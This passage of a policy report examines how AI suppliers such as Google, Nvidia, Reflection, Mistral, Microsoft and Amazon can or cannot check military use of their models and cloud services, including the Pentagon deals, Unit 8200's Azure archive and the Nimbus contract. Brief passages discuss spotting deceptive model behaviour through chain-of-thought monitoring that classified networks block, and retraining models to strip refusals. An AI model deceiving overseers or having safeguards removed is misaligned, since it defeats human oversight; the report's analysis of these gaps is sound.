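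Google does sell something like this. In May 2025 it announced that the Pentagon had authorised its air-gapped appliance for secret work and that customers could run Gemini at that level, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). That makes Turner's guess plausible but doesn't show what the Pentagon installed under the April deal.

The company's better argument is that it reviews public-sector contracts against its usage policies and AI principles. These reviews can affect which contracts it pursues. In February 2026 Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. It officially cited a lack of resources, but internal records showed that the withdrawal followed an ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*, which cites Bloomberg.

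In that contest, however, Google knew what it would be building. Hassabis has said the company's test for such work is whether the benefits "substantially outweigh the risk of harm", and Turner asks how Google can apply that test to uses it will never hear about. Google could reasonably reply that it weighed the arrangement as a whole, expecting mostly harmless staff work and believing that democracies need good AI. But that is a single judgment about the customer, made at signing, and Google has no reported way of finding out if it was wrong.

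The critics inside Google wanted different things. The letter to Pichai asked him to reject every classified contract, because secrecy would keep Google's own representatives from knowing about the uses. Turner signed it but thought this demand was too broad. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who resigned in October, told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she objected to helping any armed forces kill people, whether Israeli or American, so an auditor would hardly have satisfied her. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher who left the same month, might have been satisfied with one. He told the BBC that Google's oversight was not meaningful or sufficient for military and classified settings.

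Turner also raised a problem separate from misuse by soldiers. Developers look for deceptive behaviour in a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it answers. Google's specialists cannot read those notes on a classified network, and Turner doubts that the military will by default have trained staff who do. The lack of access that prevents Google from seeing forbidden requests could therefore also let a malfunctioning model go undetected.

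### The released papers on Google and xAI

The contract papers that The Intercept obtained in September 2026 add little to the press reports. Under Google's 2025 prototype agreement, the company briefs the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI and leads seminars on "responsible AI" deployment. Google could do both without learning whether officers use its models responsibly.

xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to "all lawful use" on classified networks before Google did. Nobody has published wording from its classified agreement comparable to the passages leaked from Google's, and xAI did not answer The Intercept's questions about its contracts.

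The released papers on both companies lack a "System Oversight" section like OpenAI's, but this is weak evidence that their agreements for classified networks lack one. The papers mostly concern earlier prototype work, where such a section may have seemed unnecessary, and as of September 2026 the government had not released either company's agreement for classified networks. Google's April amendment could contain an oversight section that no journalist has seen. If the leaked sentence on vetoes is accurate, that section could give Google information but probably not the power to stop lawful operations.

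### Eight suppliers and one buyer

On 1 May, four days after Google signed, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". Its release lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover Impact Level 6 networks, which hold secret data, and Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense describes as a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. Oracle (2026) described its own agreement as "for lawful use". In its release, the Pentagon praises developers that "enable the full and effective use of their capabilities" and does not mention limits beyond the law or any way for a supplier to check on use.

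The release also promises a design that "prevents AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on one supplier. Any large buyer would want that, since a single supplier can raise its prices or suffer an outage. But Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic, made clear that the purpose was also political. In a news report that Turner quotes, he said the Pentagon would "never again" rely on a single AI provider and called the new agreements a "counterstatement" to the Anthropic dispute.

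As a hypothetical example of how this affects a supplier's bargaining power, suppose a military command values the best model at $100 million a year, and letting the supplier inspect its logs would reduce that value by $10 million. If nobody else sells a usable model, the command accepts the inspections because the model is still worth $90 million to it. If a rival offers a model worth $95 million at the same price and doesn't ask for logs, the command switches. The first supplier can then insist only on checks that reduce its model's value to the command by less than $5 million. That margin shrinks as the rival's model improves.

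The Pentagon had somewhat less choice than the list of eight suggests. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are on it largely as cloud companies, and several of the eight host other developers' models. Nvidia and Reflection offer open models that the military can run without permission. But one capable rival is enough to weaken a company's demand for checks, and the Pentagon had at least OpenAI, Google and xAI.

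The suppliers could avoid this if they all insisted on the same checks. Turner hoped that a refusal by Google, following Anthropic's, might persuade OpenAI to refuse too, although he concedes that xAI would have signed regardless. A refusal by one company did not end Project Maven. After about 4,000 employees signed a petition against the project in 2018, Google let the contract lapse, but Palantir took over the work, which has since grown into a $13 billion programme, according to Tom's Hardware.

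In March 2026, some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven and because several of its researchers had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, according to a New York Times report that Turner quotes. A reputation for scruples can make a customer less willing to sign with a company when other sellers are available.

Competition has not yet made suppliers fully interchangeable. In the week of Google's deal, Axios reported that the Pentagon was still using Anthropic's models, two months after the order to phase them out and while the two sides fought in court. A supplier whose product is already built into working systems may therefore keep some leverage for a while. The better time to ask for a right to inspect logs is before signing, but at that point the buyer can turn to seven other companies.

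Having several suppliers also makes misuse harder to detect. The analyst with forty location records could send a third of them to each of three suppliers' models. Even a supplier with full access to its own logs would see only about thirteen ordinary-looking requests, and only the government could combine the three sets.

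## Models handed over to the military: open weights and in-house hosting

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mostly sell access to models whose weights they keep secret. Two of the eight companies in the Pentagon's May 2026 announcement, Nvidia and Reflection, build open-weight models. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* describes these as models that "anyone can download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". A supplier can also install a copy of a model on a military's own computers while keeping the weights secret from the public.

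Either way, the supplier loses most of its influence over how the model is used. Suppose the analyst's agency in the earlier example has the weights on its own servers, where the supplier cannot screen the forty requests. The agency's engineers can retrain the model to remove any refusals, copy the altered version to other offices and ignore the supplier's later safeguards. The model keeps working even if the supplier hears about the file and cancels the contract.

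### A copy, a right and a working system

Constantin (2026), in *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*, quotes Reflection's chief executive, Misha Laskin, as saying, "The only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open." "Own" could mean having a copy of the weights, having legal rights in them, or being able to run the model, and a military can have any of these without the others.

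A model is a file, so a stolen copy works as well as a licensed one. Legal rights determine what the holder may do with it, such as retrain it or pass it to a contractor. Paying for a system doesn't always bring those rights. Toh and Mullins point out that taxpayers funded the development of the Maven Smart System, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military.

Running a large model takes a lot of hardware. Reflection's first model, Beam, has 501 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), according to FutureSearch. At two bytes each, they take up about a terabyte of memory. Compressing them to half a byte each reduces that to about 250 gigabytes, still far more than an ordinary laptop can hold. The military also needs engineers and an approved connection to its classified systems. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, said he could not simply switch on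 other models when the department fell out with Anthropic because these systems "take a lot of work to integrate on", Defense One reported. An agency with its own weights still depends on Palantir if it can run them only inside Palantir's software.

Legal rights can achieve little once copies of a model are in circulation, as Meta discovered in 2024. The company had published the weights of its Llama models under terms that barred military use. On 1 November, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, had used an early Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for processing military intelligence. Meta replied that this use was unauthorised, but it had no way to take the model back. Meta would probably never have known about the tool if the researchers had not described it in a paper.

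Within days, Meta announced that American national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that the company wanted to support the security of America and its closest allies. Fortune (2024) suggested he was also trying to present Meta's version of open-source AI as the correct one. The ban on military use had presumably kept many American defence contractors away from Llama, because breaking it could have led to lawsuits and harmed their reputations. It did not stop the Chinese researchers, whom Meta had little practical means of suing.

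### Nvidia and Reflection

Nvidia's agreement with the Pentagon covers its Nemotron models, which companies use to build agents, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima. Nvidia publishes Nemotron's weights and training data for use in data centres, in the cloud and on devices in the field, according to its *LLM Info* (2026).

The agreement is not public. A person familiar with it told Bloomberg that Nvidia had promised not to impose any usage policy or model licence stricter than US law and the Constitution (Bloomberg, carried by Advisor Perspectives, 2026). The promise reportedly covers developing autonomous weapons. The Pentagon must respect Americans' civil liberties and constitutional rights under the law when it uses Nvidia's "models, weights, or other capabilities", but Bloomberg found no clearly stipulated way to monitor whether it does.

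Anthropic banned two uses, although compliance was hard to check. If Bloomberg's source is right, Nvidia has given up its restrictions on use as well as information about that use. Its waiver of "model licenses" matters because the developer's public licence is the main legal limit on an open-weight model that anyone can download. Meta could at least call the Chinese researchers' use unauthorised, but Nvidia could not say the same of the analyst's file if the agency had bought the phone records lawfully.

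The terms may differ between suppliers. The Journal reported that many of the companies with new agreements said theirs included commitments against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Daily Herald reported that, under one unnamed company's agreement, humans should oversee any mission in which the AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously.

The Pentagon could download open-weight models for free, but it signed a contract because it also wanted help installing them. All eight companies "will provide resources to deploy their capabilities" on secret and higher networks, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) noted that the department did not announce when the models would be available or what it was paying, if anything. Some of the companies were still settling the details.

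Nvidia's *Open Models, Closed Environments* describes how government agencies can run Nemotron on air-gapped networks through Palantir. Agencies can retrain the model on their own data and keep "full ownership of the resulting models", including the weights. The system is supposed to be fully auditable, with the customer controlling the audit records. An honest agency could use these records to catch a rogue analyst, and a government inspector could ask to see them, but Nvidia has no stated right to request them.

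Nvidia gives up less by handing over a model than Anthropic would. Nvidia mainly sells chips, which an agency needs to run models on its own computers. Anthropic's business depends on customers paying to use Claude, so a copy that runs without the company would directly threaten its income.

Reflection, an Nvidia-backed company, had no public model when it signed. In July, Senator Warren asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth why the department had chosen Reflection, requested the full terms of all eight agreements, and asked whether they were identical (Warren 2026, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*). In its public comment in May, Reflection described only a "shared understanding with the Pentagon".

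The company announced Beam on 5 October 2026 and published the weights on 16 October under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use and alter the model for any purpose. Any limits in the Pentagon agreement would have little effect unless they covered every copy of Beam, because the department could otherwise download the model under the public licence.

Reflection also published instructions for retraining Beam and tools that measure how a change affects its abilities and safety guardrails (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*). An agency can use these tools to check that retraining for, say, translation hasn't weakened the model's refusals, or to see whether a deliberate attempt to remove the refusals has succeeded.

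### Mistral and the French armed forces

In December 2025, France's armed forces ministry awarded a three-year framework agreement to Mistral, a Paris company that develops both open and closed models. AMIAD, the ministry's AI agency, oversees the agreement, which also covers public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission. Mistral said it would deploy its products "on France's own infrastructure" and fine-tune models on defence data (Marchandon, 2026, *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*).

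This strongly suggests that the ministry will have copies of some models, but it does not show what the ministry is allowed to do with them. Mistral could install a model on a French server and still forbid the ministry to retrain or move it. Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* lists several possible set-ups, including private clouds and machines on the ministry's premises. France also has a classified AI supercomputer, Asgard, on which it could run large models itself, though neither account places Mistral's models there.

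Less is public about limits on use. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* prohibits content for activities with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development, military and warfare". This seems to conflict with the company's contracts with the French, Singaporean and Luxembourg armed forces. However, ConductAtlas, which analyses companies' terms, reads the policy as not covering models that customers host themselves or reach through a partner's infrastructure. If so, any limits on the French military's use must come from the framework agreement, whose text is not public, or from French and international law.

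Mistral does not seem to want a say in how customers use its models. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in May 2026 that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business", according to an AFP report in Space War. Defence accounted for 10 to 15 percent of the company's revenue. The Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic leave decisions about use to its customer, and on the public evidence, the French ministry got this from Mistral without a dispute. AMIAD might check how officers use the models, but it is part of the same ministry.

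The arrangement could later extend to equipment in the field. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) describes how AMIAD and Mistral are also researching robotics and embedded systems (computers built into other devices). A model on such a device could work without a connection to AMIAD or Mistral.

### Why armed forces want their own copy

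Since its quarrel with Anthropic, the Pentagon's strongest reason for hosting models itself has been continuity. In *A retired general's warning*, Dees (2026) shares the department's objection that renting closed models gives private firms "effective veto power" over how the country uses AI. Dees, a retired major general, wants the government and its allies to have open models that they can audit, adapt and deploy without outside constraint.

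This worry predates AI. In 2006, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Air Force wanted its own depots to be able to maintain the C-17 transport plane but had not bought the technical data they needed. Some subcontractors then declined to provide the data. Trope traces the Pentagon's current interest in rights to AI models to experiences like this.

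Secrecy matters too, because a week of prompts from a military headquarters could reveal its plans. A unit in the field may have no connection to a distant data centre. The military may also want a model to behave differently from the version sold to the public. Michael told DefenseScoop that the department wanted guardrails, but ones "tuned for military applications". A military that has the weights can do this tuning itself instead of having to persuade the supplier to do it.

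For France, a foreign supplier might be the unreliable one. An American company has to obey American law, including on data, and the US government could order it to stop serving a customer. Running a French company's model on French machines removes much of that risk.

However, a military that holds its own copy of a model may have to settle for a weaker or older one. Open models still trail the best closed ones in many cases (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*). In Reflection's own tests, Beam performed about as well as GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that its developer had replaced by August. A military with a private copy of a closed model can keep using it for years, but it needs the supplier for the next version. That gives the supplier some leverage over a customer that wants new models within 30 days of release, as Hegseth ordered in January. This leverage works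 slowly and doesn't stop misuse that is already under way.

### What the Pentagon can demand

In August 2025 the Pentagon published guidance on intellectual property in AI programmes. It lists weights under "model data", which determines whether the government can maintain a model, retrain it and modify its behaviour. If a programme will retrain a model or move it between platforms, officials are supposed to plan how to secure rights to the weights, the training data and the supporting documents. Trope counts nine references to retraining in the fifteen-page document.

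The guidance tells officials what to seek, but what they can insist on depends largely on who paid for the work. Under long-standing defence purchasing rules, the government gets very broad rights in software and technical data developed entirely with its money, narrower rights where both sides paid, and limited rights where the company paid for everything. For commercial software, the government normally accepts the licence the company offers the public and needs the company's agreement for any further rights. These rules were written without AI models in mind, so lawyers can argue over whether weights count as software, technical data or something else.

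Private money paid for most of the development of Claude and its main rivals, so these rules give the Pentagon little claim to their weights. It would have a better claim to work it had funded, such as retraining a model on military records. But the retrained model would be a modified copy of the developer's model, and rights in the modifications may be of little use without a licence to the original.

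Other transaction agreements fall outside these rules, so each side can ask for any terms it wants. A well-advised Pentagon negotiator would ask for delivery of the weights as well as the right to change them, because the Pentagon can't use a right to retrain if the contract only gives it access to a running model. The August guidance acknowledges that buying AI as a service "may add complexity".

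Trope's main criticism is that the guidance leaves open who will do the retraining. It could be the supplier, the Pentagon or another contractor, possibly a competitor of the supplier. In his example, the military buys a system for aerial reconnaissance and later retrains it to pick targets for an armed drone. Even if the original contract forbade that use, a supplier that had handed over the weights and the right to retrain them would have given the military the means to break the limit, and would probably not find out if it did.

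### Why suppliers refuse

Trope writes that AI developers treat the model as a "crown jewel" and tend to keep its inner workings hidden from outsiders. A competitor with the weights could reproduce years of expensive work, and a hostile government could use them for cyberattacks. Each extra copy increases the risk of theft. Classified data centres are well guarded, but an enemy can shoot down a drone carrying a copy and take its computer apart. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that senators from both parties want the Pentagon's largest AI contractors to disclose who has access to their weights and to report any theft within 72 hours.

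The other reasons concern the customer itself. A military able to retrain Claude's weights could remove the trained refusals, which are Anthropic's last technical safeguard on classified networks. It could also give copies to allies or police agencies that Anthropic would never have accepted as customers.

Suppliers also have a commercial interest in making these arguments. An opinion article in Stars and Stripes (2026) suggests that Anthropic may prefer limits on open models because such limits reduce competition, and that it can present this preference as a safety concern. That may well be part of the motive, but it doesn't reduce the risk of theft or retraining.

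A company can set different access terms for different models. OpenAI promises to offer the Pentagon its main models only through the cloud. In 2025, however, it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which customers can install on air-gapped government servers, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military*. The cloud-only promise therefore keeps OpenAI's more capable models from being run in the field, but the military can still run the open-weight models there.

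### Keeping the weights without seeing the use

A supplier that keeps its model's weights still needs a verification right unless it also runs the model or receives data from whoever does. Anthropic, for example, received no prompts from customers who used Claude in the AWS Top Secret cloud, even though they got no copy of the weights. Such an arrangement protects the supplier's property but doesn't let it tell whether analysts are following the rules.

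Locked hardware would not change this by itself. A supplier could install a sealed machine in a military data centre that let officers query the model but not extract its weights. The agency couldn't retrain the model or copy it to a laptop, which is a real improvement over handing the same agency Nemotron. But to notice the analyst's forty requests, the supplier would still need to read the logs or have someone it trusted read them.

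In theory, the arrangement could be reversed, with a military holding the weights and agreeing to show its logs to an independent auditor. That auditor might learn far more about the military's conduct than Anthropic ever did, but would have to know the logs were complete. An agency with the weights can run a second copy on another server with logging switched off, and show the auditor clean logs from the first. This is much harder if the weights exist only on machines that the auditor can identify and inspect. Withholding the weights therefore makes the results of a check easier to believe, though it can't replace the right to check.

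## Microsoft, Google and Amazon in Israel: enforcement and contracts that forbid it

In September 2025 Microsoft switched off some of the cloud storage and AI services it sold to an Israeli military intelligence unit, after finding evidence that supported press reports of mass surveillance. This is one of the few public cases of a supplier enforcing a use restriction against a military. Microsoft relied on its own business records and did not read any of the unit's data. It found the evidence only after journalists had reported what the unit was storing and where. Google and Amazon, which share a large cloud contract with the Israeli government, have reportedly agreed never to cut off service in this way.

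### The May 2025 review

Microsoft sold Israel's defence ministry software, professional services, space on its Azure cloud platform, and translation and other AI services. The ministry bought them on standard commercial terms, so it had to follow Microsoft's acceptable use policy and AI code of conduct, which require human oversight and forbid harmful uses.

Employees and members of the public raised concerns about press reports that the Israeli army was using Microsoft's Azure and AI technology to target civilians in Gaza. Microsoft reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm, which it did not name, to do more fact-finding. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. On 15 May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken Microsoft's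 terms.

Microsoft also said in the announcement that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers and devices, and that it could not see the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied. The review therefore could not rule out misuse in either place. But the data that caused the scandal three months later was on Microsoft's own servers, so these gaps do not explain why the review missed it.

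### The archive of phone calls

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, roughly Israel's equivalent of the American NSA, was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Their joint investigation, published by +972 Magazine as *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from the company and Israeli intelligence.

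The unit's own servers could store the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects, while Azure let it store the calls of millions. Several sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour". The leaked documents suggest that by July 2025 Microsoft's Dutch data centres held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, enough for about 200 million hours of audio, though the reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said officers had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several said it had saved Israeli lives by helping to prevent attacks.

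Accounts differ on how much Microsoft knew. In late 2021 the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the company's engineers then helped build a separate area for the unit inside Azure. Microsoft said the project was about cybersecurity, that Nadella attended the meeting for only ten minutes, and that the company had never known of any surveillance of civilians. An intelligence source said executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to know exactly what the unit was storing, but "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out", because the unit had told them it was running out of space for audio files. Both accounts could be true if people at the subsidiary guessed but did not tell headquarters.

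After publication, the army denied that Microsoft was helping or had ever helped it store or process data, but Microsoft's next review contradicted this.

### What business records can show

On 15 August Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling, supported by technical consultants, to investigate the new allegations. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff on 25 September that the company does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. He also said it does not open customers' content in such an investigation, so the reviewers had worked from financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages. According to his *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, they found evidence for "elements of" the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled specified subscriptions.

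Each kind of record that a supplier holds can answer some questions about use but not others.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bills and usage totals | Which account used which service, where, when and how much | What the files contain |
| Emails and project documents | What the customer told staff it planned, and what staff suspected | Whether the customer carried out the plan |
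| Interviews with employees | What engineers saw while working with the customer | Anything they may not or will not tell |
| The customer's files, which Microsoft did not read | Whose calls the unit kept | How officers used the recordings |

A bill for storing 11,500 terabytes in the Netherlands is consistent with an archive of phone calls, but also with drone video or ordinary backups. The estimate of 200 million hours assumes that the data is audio. Emails about audio files, or a large bill for automatic transcription, would make the case that the data was phone calls much stronger. Microsoft has not disclosed which AI services the unit used or what the emails contained, so outsiders cannot judge how strong its evidence was.

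Business records are best at revealing large-scale misuse, because storing and processing a population's phone calls costs a lot of money. They would not reveal the analyst in the earlier example, whose forty requests about one citizen would add very little to an agency's monthly bill. A classifier that screens prompts might catch the analyst, but it would not detect an archive of recordings that nobody had yet given to a model.

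Microsoft acted without publicly claiming to have proved a breach. Sources told the Guardian that the company had informed Israeli officials that the unit had violated its terms (Davies and Abraham 2025, *Israel/OPT*), but Smith's letter to staff was more cautious. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, says the company also invited the ministry to show that its use of the disabled services had complied with the terms. Microsoft has not reported that the ministry provided any such evidence. The files would have settled the matter, but The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* points out that nobody on Microsoft's side ever examined them.

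This is a workable way to enforce a limit without reading secrets. The supplier collects enough circumstantial evidence to justify a suspicion, and the customer can use its own files to clear itself. But an intelligence agency that had done nothing wrong might be unable to prove it without revealing what it collects. Microsoft could act on a suspicion because, as Smith wrote, it is a company and decides what to offer its customers. Under the standard federal clause, a supplier to a US agency would have had to keep the service running while it pursued its claim.

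Microsoft also had good reason not to open the files. Smith told staff that protecting privacy has business value because customers need to trust the company's services. A bank or a foreign government might well leave a cloud company that searched a customer's files because of a newspaper article.

### Journalists and staff as a check

The second review found evidence that the first had missed, although both relied on internal documents and neither involved reading the ministry's files. The bills for Dutch storage presumably already existed in May. But the first review had mostly looked for evidence that the army had used Microsoft's technology to target or harm people, whereas the journalists alleged mass surveillance and specified the unit, the kind of data and the country. Microsoft called the allegations "additional and precise". Smith thanked the Guardian and said its sources outside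 the company had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

Microsoft's Israeli staff may also have kept information from headquarters. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel* reported that the company sent a team to Israel in spring 2026 to examine the subsidiary's dealings with the defence ministry, especially how reliably the subsidiary had reported to global management. According to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, the team questioned the subsidiary's general manager, Alon Haimovich, about a claim that its managers had not been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. The company was apparently concerned that other military units were also breaking its terms.

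Haimovich left at the end of May. Several managers in the subsidiary's governance department also left. Microsoft's *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* (2026) praised his record and said he was moving to a new career in technology and AI. The company has published no findings about him or his colleagues, so the claim that they misled headquarters rests on press reports.

*Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from IHRB, a think tank on business and human rights, credits external journalism for Microsoft's actions, rather than internal criticism or whistleblowing. That distinction is too sharp, because the journalists had obtained leaked Microsoft documents and some of their sources were from the company. People inside Microsoft knew enough to raise the alarm, but the company's leaders got the information from a newspaper.

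Secrecy rules may be partly to blame, because an employee with an Israeli security clearance may not be free to tell a manager in the United States what a military customer is doing. Anthropic's cleared engineers would presumably have faced the same difficulty on American networks. In its June summary, Microsoft promised to look at how it manages clearances in certain countries outside the US. It also promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts, periodic reviews of its policies, more guidance for staff, and further ways for them to raise concerns. It had already opened a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously about how customers use its technology. None of these measures gives Microsoft a right to inspect a customer's use, so it will still depend heavily on somebody deciding to report a problem.

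Leaks are an unreliable check. Many people knew something about Unit 8200's project, which involved engineers from two organisations over several years and which Microsoft expected to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars. But the first article about the archive appeared almost four years after Sariel's meeting with Nadella. Far fewer people would be able to expose a small team misusing a model on an air-gapped network.

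### Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing and AI to Israel's government, including its security services and military units, for an initial seven years. In October 2025 the three outlets that had exposed the phone-call archive reported on leaked documents from Israel's Finance Ministry, including a final version of the contract. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink* reprints +972 Magazine's account.

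According to the documents, Google and Amazon may not restrict how Israel uses their products, even if the use breaks their terms of service or the companies later change their policies. If they cut off service for such a reason, they face legal action and heavy financial penalties. A Finance Ministry analysis says that Israel may "make use of any service" as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. A government memo noted that the companies had agreed to "subordinate" their own terms to the contract.

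The reported terms therefore override the companies' own usage rules and bar them from suspending service to enforce them. Amazon told the reporters that it doesn't have "visibility into" its customers' workloads, so it also appears to lack the information needed to detect misuse. If Unit 8200 put the archive on Amazon's cloud under Nimbus, Amazon would breach its contract by disabling the unit's services as Microsoft did, even after a newspaper report as detailed as the Guardian's in August 2025. Google's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon reportedly denies it any veto over lawful operations, which is a similar concession, though no one has reported penalties in it.

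Israeli officials wanted these terms because they feared that activists would sue in European courts, or that employees and shareholders would press the companies to drop Israel as a customer. A government that moves its agencies' data to two foreign companies has good reason to worry about this, since it could lose services that have nothing to do with the army. The Pentagon later went further and treated a supplier's supposed power to withdraw service as a security threat. But the reported terms protect prohibited uses as fully as ordinary ones. Israel could have protected itself with a long notice period and help in moving its data, while still letting the companies end a use that broke their rules.

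The contract also reportedly makes it harder for foreign courts to investigate in secret. A court that orders a cloud company to hand over a customer's data may forbid the company to tell the customer. Under Nimbus, the company would then have to send Israel a coded payment within 24 hours of the handover. The amount is based on the requesting country's dialling code, so 1,000 shekels would mean the United States (code 1) and 3,900 would mean Italy (code 39). If that payment would break the court's order, the company would instead pay 100,000 shekels, which would show that a handover took place without identifying the country. Israeli officials acknowledged in the documents that this "might collide" with American law.

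Google said it was "false" to imply that it was involved in anything illegal, and rejected the idea that it would evade its legal obligations. It did not say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. Its spokesperson said the company had been "very clear" about the terms of service and acceptable use policy that govern Nimbus, and that nothing had changed. But The Intercept reported in 2024 that an "adjusted" set of policies applied, and cited an email in which a Google lawyer warned that the company would have to accept a non-negotiable contract favourable to the government. Both accounts could be accurate, because the spokesperson may have meant the adjusted policies.

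Amazon said it had no processes for getting around its duty to keep lawful orders confidential. Neither company answered when asked whether it had ever sent a coded payment. Israel's Finance Ministry called the suggestion that it makes companies break the law "baseless", but confirmed that both have "stringent contractual obligations that safeguard Israel's vital interests".

Google and Amazon reportedly beat Microsoft to the contract partly because they were willing to accept these terms. Microsoft kept the power to cut off Unit 8200 partly because it had lost the bid. EFF, an American digital rights group, has asked Google and Amazon to disclose how they monitor and enforce their AI principles in Nimbus. If the leaked terms are accurate, the companies may have little enforcement to disclose.

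### What the cut-off changed

Microsoft cut off Unit 8200's access to some Azure storage and AI services but has not said exactly which, as EFF complained in May 2026. The ministry's other business with the company continued, including cybersecurity work. A spokesperson for campaigners against the contracts told SiliconANGLE (2025) that Microsoft had disabled only "a small subset of services to only one unit".

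Microsoft disabled the services about seven weeks after the first article, but Unit 8200 appears to have moved its archive of recordings out of the Netherlands within days of that article. Intelligence sources told Davies and Abraham that the unit planned to put the data on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the army commented, and no one has publicly confirmed that the data arrived there.

The army has since reduced its reliance on Microsoft more broadly. In May 2026 Globes cited estimates that a large share of the defence units' cloud computing had recently gone to Amazon and Google, and that Microsoft now mostly supplied simple products such as desktop software. The ministry's contract with Microsoft is due for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly want to continue on a smaller scale.

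As far as anyone knows, Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance, but the surveillance probably continued. Microsoft's decision may even have moved the work to a company that has promised not to interfere. That doesn't make the decision wrong, because a company can have a duty not to help with something it cannot prevent. The decision also inconvenienced Unit 8200 and led Microsoft to examine other units. But the next government to negotiate with a cloud company will know what happened, and may ask for terms like those in the Nimbus contract.

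Withdrawing an AI model could be more effective than withdrawing storage. One company's storage is much like another's, and the unit apparently moved an enormous archive in days. But a customer that can't switch so quickly, as the Pentagon couldn't when it used Claude, has more reason to seek a contract that forbids the supplier from withdrawing service.

European regulators could become another check because they can ask for information that Microsoft chooses not to look at. Israel's Justice Ministry warned in 2022 that European laws on human rights in supply chains might lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties has since complained to Ireland's data protection regulator about the phone-call archive, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland*.

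On 7 December 2026 two campaign groups, The Rights Forum and Eko, asked the Dutch regulator to investigate another use of Microsoft's servers, the Israeli military app Al Munasseq. Palestinians must use the app to apply for permits to work, get medical care or visit family. The groups cited logs from a Microsoft whistleblower, which Amnesty International's Security Lab had reviewed. They say the logs show Microsoft's Dutch servers handling security and authentication for the app, including a check in which permit holders send a selfie with their GPS location to confirm that they have returned to the West Bank. The Israeli unit that runs the app said it complies with national privacy rules.

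As in 2025, the lead came from leaked internal records. Microsoft told the Turkish news agency Anadolu that it would answer regulators' questions but does not monitor customers' workloads "for data protection reasons" (*Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*). Ireland's regulator, which has received a separate complaint about parts of the app hosted in Irish data centres, said in early December that it was still waiting for the company's answers.

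## The court rulings on whether a supplier's limits make it a security risk

Israel reportedly guarded against losing its cloud services by forbidding Google and Amazon from cutting them off. The Pentagon had a similar worry about Anthropic and used security law to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. In August 2026 a trial judge in San Francisco struck it down, but in September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law.

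### Two statutes and two courts

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, four days after announcing it on X. He relied on two laws. The older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2011 and lets the secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems, such as those for intelligence work or commanding forces. It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage such a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. The secretary must first determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must tell Congress which ones he considered.

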